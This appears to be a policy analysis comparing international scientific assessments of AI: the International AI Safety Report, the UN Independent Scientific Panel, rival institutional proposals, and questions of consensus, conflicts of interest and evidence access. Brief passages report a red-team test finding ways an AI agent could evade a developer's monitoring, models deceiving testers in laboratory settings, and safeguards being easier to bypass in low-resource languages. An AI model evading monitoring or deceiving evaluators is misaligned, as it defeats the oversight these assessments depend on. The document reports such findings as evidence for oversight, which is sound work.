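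They justified this by what they call the evidence dilemma, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientific evidence is scarcest, so careful expert judgement is most useful there. The argument seems sound to me only as far as the division of labour holds. A minister can ask a data protection authority about privacy, but has far fewer places to ask whether a chatbot could help a novice to make a biological weapon.

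A narrow report also gives people less to disagree about. Pouget and colleagues warn that a wider scope slows the work and offers "more surface area for disagreement", although it may win over more countries.

Choosing a scope also means choosing which harms to examine. Pouget and colleagues point out that advanced AI is only a small part of AI, and that recommendation algorithms and facial recognition already affect societies on a large scale. The 2026 edition was due to be showcased at India's AI summit, yet it has no counterpart to the earlier section on the gap in AI research between countries. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. Readers will have to look elsewhere for most of the evidence on these issues.

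### The proposal for a scientific conference

All three reports depended on a government to commission them. Researchers could organise part of the work themselves, as Bommasani (2025) proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is a leading annual conference on AI research, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, has written for every edition of the Safety Report and calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

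Bommasani distinguishes synthesising evidence from forming a consensus. Synthesis means gathering and weighing studies, and it can include reporting any agreement that already exists. Forming a consensus means bringing together experts who disagree and having them argue until they find common ground, or at least agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. Bommasani, who wrote before states created the UN Panel, found no established process that did this for AI policy. He did not want to give the task to the Safety Report, which already takes more than a hundred people many months.

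NeurIPS would begin with three inexpensive trials. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track for papers would encourage surveys of expert opinion and analyses of conflicting results, which bring AI researchers less prestige than new findings do. The conference would also stage debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after, to find out how much they agree.

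Bommasani suggests two subjects on which policy already depends on technical judgement. One is which model evaluations to trust. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but experts have not agreed on what that is. The other is where to set the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. An executive order under President Biden set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation, and researchers still dispute whether computation is a good proxy for risk.

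The conference's most obvious weakness is its ties to industry. AI companies send many of the participants, have people in the conference's leadership and provide much of its funding. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But the reviewing rules mainly stop people from judging their colleagues' work. They would do little if a large part of the audience shared an interest in a particular outcome, such as a high threshold that exempts most models.

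The proposal also lacks government involvement, which Bommasani himself counts among the reasons for the IPCC's credibility. No government would have a comparable stake in a NeurIPS statement. To the objection that AI researchers are too divided, he answers that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. His answer is plausible for evaluations and thresholds but less so for extreme risks, on which he says AI experts disagree most. He also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC has played down extreme possibilities in its search for consensus. A conference that sought consensus could therefore lose scientists' freedom to discuss uncertain futures openly, one of the main advantages of leaving the work to them.

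### Objections to the model

Pouget and colleagues favoured a scientist-led report, and one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the Safety Report. They still found several faults in its interim version, and later editions have corrected only some of these.

Few countries take part, and most of those are rich. Seats on the advisory panel went to the countries Britain invited to Bletchley, and only three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are African. The organisers have since recruited more reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, and published the 2025 summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. But the 2026 edition lists no new countries on the panel. It still lists China but not the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and was on both earlier lists.

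Another complaint, made by Pouget and colleagues, is that the UK government set the rules unilaterally. The government says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed to them. Both may be true. The government published the rules on 1 February 2024, together with the list of panel members, so the panel can't have had much time to shape them. In any case, the government had already made the most important choice by picking Bengio as chair, and the rules then gave him the last word. His reputation has helped to make this acceptable, but the rules do not say how to choose a successor. He now also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so two of the main assessments depend heavily on him.

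Many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. The independent scientists' report still covers the benefits only briefly and leaves a full account to others. Its narrower scope in 2026 moved it further from what these governments want. This is defensible as long as some other body assesses the benefits well.

The report also has no permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates. They judged the OECD the most competent, but its members are mostly wealthy and Western-aligned, and China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The network of national AI institutes had technical experts and close contacts with companies, but included even fewer countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was independent and inclusive, but it often raises money project by project. In 2025 the UK government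 promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term host. A year later the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The institute also tests AI models, so it helps to run an assessment that covers some of its own evidence. A British government with other priorities could also end the arrangement.

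At the summit in India, Bengio later proposed that scientists go further and set out possible policies and their likely consequences without recommending any of them, as Digital Watch reported. This would make the work more useful to ministers with few advisers. But someone would have to decide which policies to include, and a panel that can only give advice would have no power to settle that.

It is also unclear how far governments will act on findings they have not approved. Pouget and colleagues cite the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change as an encouraging precedent. The UK government commissioned it outside any UN process, but the UN drew on it because of its quality. The Safety Report has weaker visible signs of support. Ministers from Britain, France, India and South Korea have written forewords, but these do not commit their governments to any particular finding.

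## The case for dividing the work

Governments may ignore a report that scientists control, but a summary that they approve takes years to produce. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed that different bodies produce the two. Their ideal assessment would appear at least once a year and cover every important AI issue. It would also meet high scientific standards, use current data, draw on people from all regions, and persuade governments to accept the results. They thought each aim was hard on its own, and doubted that any single organisation, including the UN, could achieve them all in one process.

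### Where the aims conflict

Assessments take longer when governments help to draft them, because each delegation has to read the text, consult ministries at home and negotiate changes. Political interests can also weaken the findings during this process. The UN Panel's first months suggest that including scientists from many countries need not be slow. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and they published a preliminary report less than four months after their first meeting. But at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the Panel, and its members represent only themselves, so a government that wants its own say will not count this as inclusion.

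It is hard to make a single report both broad and coherent. A report only on advanced AI implies that advanced AI's risks deserve the most attention, which may frustrate countries more worried about missing the benefits. Pouget and colleagues had in mind low-income countries, but also China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. Even the interim Safety Report, which had a friendly audience, drew a complaint from Ireland's nominee that its general tone was "excessively negative". A broader report would meet such complaints by adding topics, but each addition would make it less coherent. Countries that care most about safety may then object that the report gives safety too little attention.

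Dividing the work does not, however, resolve the conflict between peer review and current data. AI companies hold test results, usage figures and records of what has gone wrong. Commercial rivalry and legal worries may affect what they choose to share. Independent academics have no more right to see this data than the UN does.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies, remove or aggregate the sensitive parts, and pass on the result. Governments could encourage accurate disclosure through reporting requirements and safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties for what it reveals. National AI institutes could serve as these intermediaries, although a company may deal differently with an institute that also has regulatory powers.

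### A slow report and a fast one

States and scientists would write the slow report together at the UN over several years, and it could cover the benefits of AI and a wide range of risks. Separate working groups would keep it useful to countries at different levels of AI development, and each group would work with the outside organisations that knew its subject best.

Independent academics would write the yearly report, which would cover only the risks of advanced AI. It would feed into the UN's work but also stand on its own. Unlike the Safety Report, it would have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

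Pouget and colleagues did not want the UN to run both reports. The UN had no secretariat with the technical knowledge of Britain's AI institute, and they feared that a political process within the same organisation would compromise the scientists' independence. But they conceded that a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option if the world could have only one. Their case for dividing the work therefore depends on there being enough money, experts and political will for two reports.

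### Who could host the yearly report

Possible hosts can be judged on four criteria. A competent host has the necessary money, expertise, contacts and experience. An independent host can learn from many governments and companies without falling under the influence of any. A robust host can keep working normally when its members or funders quarrel. A globally inclusive host attracts a wide range of countries, including at least those that develop and use the most advanced AI.

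| Candidate | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings as first indications, meant only for comparing the candidates. The ratings date from August 2024, and events have since weakened some of the reasons behind them.

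The network of institutes barely existed at the time, so its competence was uncertain. It rated strong on robustness because it was small and technical, which made serious quarrels seem unlikely. Ten countries and the European Union had then promised to set up institutes, but the network now consists of nine countries and the EU, still without China. It is also a less obvious host now that it has specialised. Its members agreed in December 2025 to concentrate on the science of testing AI, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

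*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first joint guidance. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model, and make their results comparable. This helps anyone writing an assessment, because test results are hard to compare when the testers used different methods. The Canadian institute also published advice on what evaluators should disclose. It favours openness, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. A trusted intermediary would need a similar rule.

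The network's independence now looks more doubtful. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared that it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Pouget and colleagues had warned that government institutes remain open to domestic political influence, and a report hosted by the network would be exposed to that influence through each of its members.

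The OECD rated highest on competence. It has long published yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and was already piloting a scheme in which AI companies report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. But its 38 member governments decide by consensus, which limits its independence. It had recently absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, whose wider membership includes India but not China.

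Since then the OECD has contributed to the Safety Report but has not become its host. The OECD's robustness rating may now be too high. Pouget and colleagues had already noted divisions among its members over advanced AI, and the members split again in the 2026 vote on appointing the UN Panel. Because the OECD works by consensus, it would find it hard to prevent such a split from affecting a report on the same subject.

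The International Science Council, whose members include the US National Academies, already has close ties with the UN. Its competence was uncertain because it was funded project by project, and because nobody knew how much companies would tell a body without government backing.

Pouget and colleagues pointed to the International Science Council's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research as a possible model. Member countries fund the committee and their delegates set its general direction, but scientists do the work, which allows it to adapt quickly. But governments have often been slow to act on its findings, and negotiations over protected areas in the Southern Ocean have continued since 2002. The council's case for hosting an AI report has also weakened since 2024, because the UN Panel already offers what the council did best, a geographically broad group of scientists linked to the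 UN.

None of the three has taken over the report from Britain. Pouget and colleagues had recommended keeping the British arrangement only until something else was ready.

### How closely to link the reports

Two reports on overlapping subjects need some connection. The most formal option would be a memorandum of understanding in which the UN publicly asked for the yearly report as an input to its own. It could also state how the UN would use the findings and what each side was responsible for. The two bodies could also give each other membership or observer status and meet regularly. Less formally, they could share advisers, experts or staff, present their work to each other, and hold joint events at the AI summits. Besides their practical use, these links would show governments that the UN took the scientists' report seriously.

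Pouget and colleagues also warned against tying the independent report too closely to a UN process. If the report had to wait for that process to finish, a diplomatic dispute could delay it by months. Its writers might also come under pressure to bring their findings into line with the UN's. The UN would face a risk too if it relied on one outside report for everything it said about advanced AI, because countries that felt left out of that report might also reject the UN's. They therefore wanted the UN to give the yearly report great weight but keep collecting its own evidence.

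Some of these links now exist, although nobody seems to have planned them together. The UN has a seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Bengio has a leading role in both assessments. Sharing an expert at this level makes it easy to exchange information but awkward for either body to contradict the other in public, a mild form of the pressure that Pouget and colleagues worried about. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the Panel, does not mention agreements with other assessments. It says only that the Panel may consult outside experts informally.

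The summits are a weaker basis for joint work than they seemed in 2024. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the meetings have grown and have hosts lined up through 2028, but that each host still sets the agenda and the secretariat is assembled anew as needed. They recommend a permanent secretariat and separate technical meetings on frontier AI. Until those exist, a joint event would depend on whether that year's host cared about the subject.

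### Dividing the work inside one institution

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) aims to gain the benefits of specialisation without creating a second institution. It gives different tasks to working groups, an expert committee and a council of states, all within the UN Panel. Trager had also worked on the two-report plan.

Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later. When something important happened, it could also write a special report on a topic its chair chose. The groups would meet every two weeks and release preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them themselves. Final versions would follow after consultation with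 the expert committee.

The expert committee would have 15 to 20 members with no current ties to industry or government. They would run the working groups and combine the results into an annual report, timed for the Global Dialogue. To make agreement easier, the report would include every credible position on a disputed question. Up to three people with industry links could join each working group, where current knowledge from companies is most useful.

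A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the committee's membership and the annual report. Individual states could add dissenting footnotes, and the council could rewrite a passage if two thirds of its members agreed. Approving the whole report would require the same majority if consensus failed. Blocking it would therefore take 14 countries, whereas a single country can hold up an IPCC summary.

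Morse and colleagues cite the governing bodies of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents, but the comparisons are imperfect. The IAEA's board, for instance, approves safety standards. Governments have a clear claim to decide what rules they will live under, but a much weaker claim to decide by vote what an AI system can do.

The voting rule also gives large blocs more power than a dissenting footnote suggests. A two-thirds majority on a council of 40 is 27 votes, and the Group of 77's 134 countries would have about 28 seats if the council's membership mirrored the General Assembly's. These countries rarely agree on everything, and Morse and colleagues also wanted seats for the leading AI countries. But a united bloc of developing countries could in principle change the scientists' wording over the objections of every country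 that builds frontier AI.

The plan needs 60 to 80 working-group members in addition to the committee, and they would produce at least nine documents a year, not counting special reports. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave because of the workload, so they wanted an established organisation to support each group and preserve its experience. For the group on capabilities and risks, they suggested Britain's AI institute, acting on behalf of the whole network, because it had already helped to produce the Safety Report. This choice would also have made it easier to merge the two reports if states wanted to.

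### What states created instead

The UN Panel follows neither plan. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to work slowly and with governments, but the Panel reports every year and governments do not approve its findings. The resolution lets the Panel create working groups but does not specify any, and the Panel has no council to amend or footnote its reports. Its mandate is universal: the whole General Assembly granted it, and it covers all non-military AI.

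As a result, the two main assessments are much more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. Scientists control both, and both appear about once a year. Nobody produces the report that was supposed to win governments' support by involving them in the writing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its role as "distinct and complementary", and contrasts its continuing work with one-off reports and time-limited initiatives. This description doesn't specify which subjects the Panel will leave to the Safety Report.

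Its early choices suggest that it will not leave many. The first thematic brief concerned loss of control over AI agents, a main subject of the Safety Report. In November 2026 the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* announced another, on what countries need to benefit from AI. Capacity-building is outside the Safety Report's scope, but this brief also finds that people can bypass AI safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. That finding belongs under both safety and access. A strict division by subject could leave it out of one report or give it too little attention in the other, which is a real drawback of splitting the work.

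### A capability found in March

To see how the arrangements differ, suppose that in March 2027 a national AI institute publishes test results showing that a new model has a dangerous hacking skill no earlier model had. The table assumes that each body follows its planned schedule, or its past practice where there is any.

| Arrangement | First assessment of the finding | Whose agreement it needs | When governments would agree to it |
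|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports (Pouget and colleagues) | About February 2028, in the yearly report | The independent academics who write it | At the end of the UN report's cycle, possibly in the 2030s |
| One institution with a council (Morse and colleagues) | Spring or summer 2027, in a special report | The working group on capabilities and risks | Probably 2028, if at least 27 of the council's 40 states approve the annual report |
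| The UN Panel as created | About June 2027, in a thematic brief | The Panel's members | Never formally |

A finding about an AI model published in March would be badly timed for the two-report plan. If the yearly report came out each February, as the Safety Report did in 2026, the finding would just miss one edition and wait most of a year for the next. Short updates, like those the Safety Report's team publishes, could avoid this delay. The plan leaves room for them by asking for a report at least once a year, but it does not provide for them. Meanwhile, the finding would go into a draft of the UN report, governments would comment, and delegates would eventually agree on a sentence about it. By then the model would probably be obsolete, so the sentence would be most useful if it described a lasting problem, such as how quickly attackers can acquire new skills from AI.

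Under Morse and colleagues' plan, the chair of the working group could start a special report at once. Even without one, the finding could go into the group's next regular report or update, within about six months. The expert committee would have little time to add it to the annual report for the Dialogue in early May, because the council would need to read the text first. The finding would more likely appear in the 2028 edition. The country where the developer is based could then add a footnote disputing the test, or seek 26 other votes to change the wording.

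The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already done something similar. It published its brief on the breach at Hugging Face on 21 September 2026, only weeks or months after the incident, by releasing it as an "advance unedited version". The June date in the table assumes a similar pace. Tony Oweke points out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel could also revise its existing work, since the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* says updates will follow through the year. Governments could question the co-chairs at their next meeting with the Assembly but could not amend the brief.

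In this example, speed depends mostly on whether a small group of experts may publish before everyone else has finished, and much less on the number of institutions. Morse and colleagues allow their working groups to do this, and the UN Panel can do it through thematic briefs. The two-report plan would be the slowest of the three to report the finding, but it is the only one in which all the participating governments would eventually have to agree on what the finding meant.

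## The case for open disagreement and independence from AI companies

Readers may not be able to tell which findings the experts argued about or who produced the evidence, whether they are reading a summary approved by 195 governments or a brief written by a few experts in weeks. Some critics think this matters more than who hosts the assessment. They would judge any host by how openly it shows disagreement and how it deals with its dependence on the companies it assesses.

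Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, applied these tests to the UN Panel's preliminary report a week after its release in July 2026. They objected that the Panel was asking the public to trust its members as scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn that trust through transparency. They stressed that the gaps they found were not evidence of capture by industry.

### The July 2026 critique

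The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. It set this standard itself, since the resolution that created it mentions neither. Yet in its preliminary report (2026), the Panel claims only "a broad consensus among its members", who need not endorse every point. It does not explain how many members had to agree before a finding was included, or how it handled dissenting views. Tucker and colleagues consider disagreement normal among 40 experts from different fields, and they think policymakers need to see it.

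The critique is a little harsh here. The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot draw confident conclusions. It explains, for instance, that productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. It also notes that some experts blame AI for recent election interference and others dispute this. But admitting that evidence is thin is different from reporting a disagreement. The Panel calls the risk that AI will help someone cause a pandemic "poorly understood". A health minister might also want to know whether most members or only a few consider it a serious danger now.

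Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel relies heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. It comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that needs developers' cooperation for much of its work. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* makes the same complaint more sharply, tracing the Panel's claims about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's security programme. Mozilla's post is better evidence than the blog allows, because Mozilla was reporting on flaws in its own browser and was well placed to confirm them, but the post is still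 not an independent test of the model.

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much and harms from existing systems too little. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. The imbalance is debatable, since the Panel gave two of its seven domain chapters to human rights, culture and children. But the Panel says only that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It does not explain how it chose them, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' research interests.

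The last complaint is about the Panel's funding. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support. The General Assembly required only that voluntary contributions be public, and a list of names arguably meets that requirement. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich countries and a technology fortune. Their article ends with two disclosures of the kind they want from the Panel: Virginia Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the site that published the article has also received Omidyar money, though the amount is not given.

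### The Panel's own safeguards

Panel members serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose conflicts of interest. According to a UN press release, Secretary-General António Guterres told them at their first meeting that they were independent of every government, company and institution, "including the United Nations".

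A promise to refuse instructions protects the Panel from pressure by ministers, but it does little about a member who owns shares in an AI company, because the shares can influence that member without any instruction. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies one at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft. Oweke adds that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. But excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the Panel of expertise, since industry funds much of AI research and employs many of the people who understand the newest systems.

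In the newsletter article *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) praises the Panel's handling of conflicts of interest. Kahl says the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from certain work. This is compatible with what Tucker and colleagues found. The UN may manage members' interests well, but it does not publish the individual declarations that would let outsiders check.

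Four days after the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it may not have affected the brief. But the ties looked worse because readers learned of them from a newspaper investigation rather than a published list.

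The Safety Report has a similar problem. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, to employ some of the report's researchers and writers. The government held no competition for the contract because the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish it or a summary, the minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Kahl presents this as a question for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio. He argues that each institution checks its own decision, but nobody may be checking how an expert's roles affect one another.

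The Panel's critics also disagree with the UN about who should support the Panel. Oweke explains that UN bodies compete for mandates and for shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret rules in their own favour. Governments therefore wanted the secretariat to do only administrative work. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policy aims, so Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between that office and the scientists.

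The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already has part of a firewall. Three staff members from the United Nations University help to edit and draft, and they answer to the Panel on substance. But the Panel also allows the secretariat to give "substantive support" when members ask for it, and nine rapporteurs from various UN bodies worked on the preliminary report. Moving the secretariat to another agency would only replace one set of policy aims with another. It seems more useful to pool donations, as Tucker and colleagues propose, so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

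### How consensus can hide a risk

Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, described the preliminary report at its launch as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to a United Nations transcript of the briefing, she explained that forty scientists who have to agree move towards the centre rather than the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She meant this as a reason to trust the report, but it is also a reason for caution, because a government preparing for the worst needs to know about more serious concerns on which the scientists might not all agree.

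Climate scientists have had this problem for longer. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently begun to flow faster, but existing models could not reproduce this, and experts could not agree on how much it might add to sea level. The IPCC therefore left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its range. It explained this in the text and warned that it could not rule out higher values, but a planner who looked only at the numbers might easily have taken 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

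Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, used this example to argue that a search for agreement can hide the outcomes that matter most. The scientists agreed on the processes their models could handle, but the main danger came from the one they could not. Since the basic science of climate change was already well established, Oppenheimer and colleagues thought it had become just as important to tell policymakers about the extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. Scientists can leave these out without anyone suppressing them, though government pressure on the wording can add to the problem.

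Something similar could happen with AI. Experts can readily agree on a model's test scores but are much less likely to agree on whether people could lose control of its successors. If assessors report only what everyone accepts, they may describe the scores in detail and say little about the larger risk.

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what later happened, and found that assessments had underestimated important changes more often than overestimated them. It also examined how scientists had treated Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and moderation make researchers more wary of sounding alarmist than of saying too little.

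This evidence has limits. Brysse and colleagues drew on a modest number of cases and found some errors in the other direction. Oppenheimer also co-wrote that paper, so the two papers are not independent. Some of the pressures on AI researchers also work against caution. Companies can gain from exaggerating what their models can do, and people who have spent years studying a danger may overestimate it. Readers therefore cannot infer from the climate record which way an AI assessment is likely to be wrong, but showing the range of expert opinion helps in either case.

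### Ways to show disagreement

The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
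| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Rating evidence and agreement separately would suit AI well. For example, assessors could report robust evidence that some models deceive their testers in the laboratory, but low agreement about how often they would do so in ordinary use. The probability scale is harder to apply, because researchers often have no sound basis for a number. Budescu and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, also found that readers took the scale's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, though printing the numbers beside the words helped. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to adopt such calibrated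 language.

A recorded dissent can show readers who disagrees and why, which a label such as "low agreement" does not. But the Irish dissent in the interim Safety Report was about the general tone, so it gave readers little help in deciding which findings to doubt. Dissents would be more useful if members named the finding they dispute, offered another reading of the evidence and explained what would settle the question. Dissents can also make a lone objector look as important as the other 39 members, which assessors could prevent by reporting how many members held each view.

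Structured expert surveys go further by asking people separately, before a group discussion can moderate their views. Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used this method on the question the IPCC had left open in 2007. They asked 22 specialists for probability ranges and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Under high emissions, a rise of more than two metres by 2100 fell within the 90 per cent range. Most of the experts' probability lay well below that, but the possibility of such a rise would still matter to a city planning sea defences.

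Surveys about AI are less reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for the same probability was 2116. The slight difference between the questions hardly justifies a 69-year gap. Assessors who use such surveys should therefore publish the exact questions and the spread of answers, and repeat the survey often. They also need some way of testing their experts, which is hard for events that have never happened.

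### Rules on conflicts of interest

Showing disagreement is less useful if readers suspect that some experts have a financial reason for their views. Tucker and colleagues compare the UN Panel with the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU. All three require declarations of interests, but they differ in how much they make public.

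| Body | Who can see the declarations | What can happen when there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The expert must resolve the conflict or give up the role |
| WHO | WHO staff; the public learns of relevant interests around meetings and in reports | WHO excludes the expert from part or all of the work |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database | Limits depend on the interest and how recent it is; current employees of drug companies cannot take part |
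| UN Panel | The UN; no individual declarations are public | Remedies include recusal, according to Kahl |

Secrecy damaged trust in the expert advice WHO received during the 2009 influenza pandemic. WHO withheld the names of the experts advising it on the emergency, partly to protect them from outside pressure. Critics then alleged that drug companies had influenced the advice. An official review chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of this, but it criticised WHO for its lack of openness.

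Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's level of openness for the UN Panel. The comparison is apt when the Panel writes about a particular company, as in its first thematic brief, because a member could then have a direct financial interest. Publishing members' interests may put off some experts who value their privacy, and they might tell a confidential committee more. A two-part form could address this by making employers, investments and research funding public and leaving private details to the committee. The form should also ask about free computing power from companies, which many AI academics depend on, and about ties to governments, given Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee.

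The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes between a person who could gain from a finding and one who sincerely holds a particular view. Much of the criticism of the Panel's priorities concerns the second kind of person, and declaring interests will not solve that problem. The remedy is to choose authors with different views, so Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to balance its writing teams as well as set up a conflicts committee.

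### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Even an assessor with no conflicts of interest would lack much of the best evidence. The UN General Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand documents. The EU's scientific panel is better placed because the AI Act lets it ask the European Commission to require information from the developer of a general-purpose model. However, confidentiality rules limit what the panel may then publish.

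Companies have begun to give some outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as four organisations that will work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

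This kind of access can produce findings that a company might not volunteer. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from Redwood Research, who found several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that when the test began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) runs, which an assessor could not have worked out from the outside.

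Governments hold their own evidence about AI and do not always share it. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without that information, an international assessor who cites the order still cannot judge how good the tests are.

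| Source of evidence | What an international assessor can use | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own tests | Published results, marked as the developer's | Unpublished tests and most raw data |
| Evaluators inside companies | Their published reports | Redacted passages and anything outside the agreed scope |
| National AI institutes | Published methods and results | Results shared only with a developer or government |
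| US testing before release | The order and press coverage | The framework's details and any unpublished results |
| Information demanded by the European Commission | Whatever the Commission makes public | Trade secrets and other confidential material |

Evaluators' reports are the most promising new source, but assessors need to allow for redactions and delays. Redactions may be reasonable, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction if it pushes a result past the literature cut-off, the date after which authors stop considering new research. Evaluators could state how much material the company removed, what kind it was and how long publication took, so that assessors could lower their confidence where important evidence was missing.

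Assessments may also rely repeatedly on the same few evaluators. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UN Panel already relies on METR's estimate of how fast AI agents are improving. If the Panel cited METR's reports on both companies alongside that estimate, the evidence would look broader than it is. An assessor would need to tell readers that all this evidence came from one organisation, whose access depends on the companies' continued consent.

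## Does government approval gain more than it costs?

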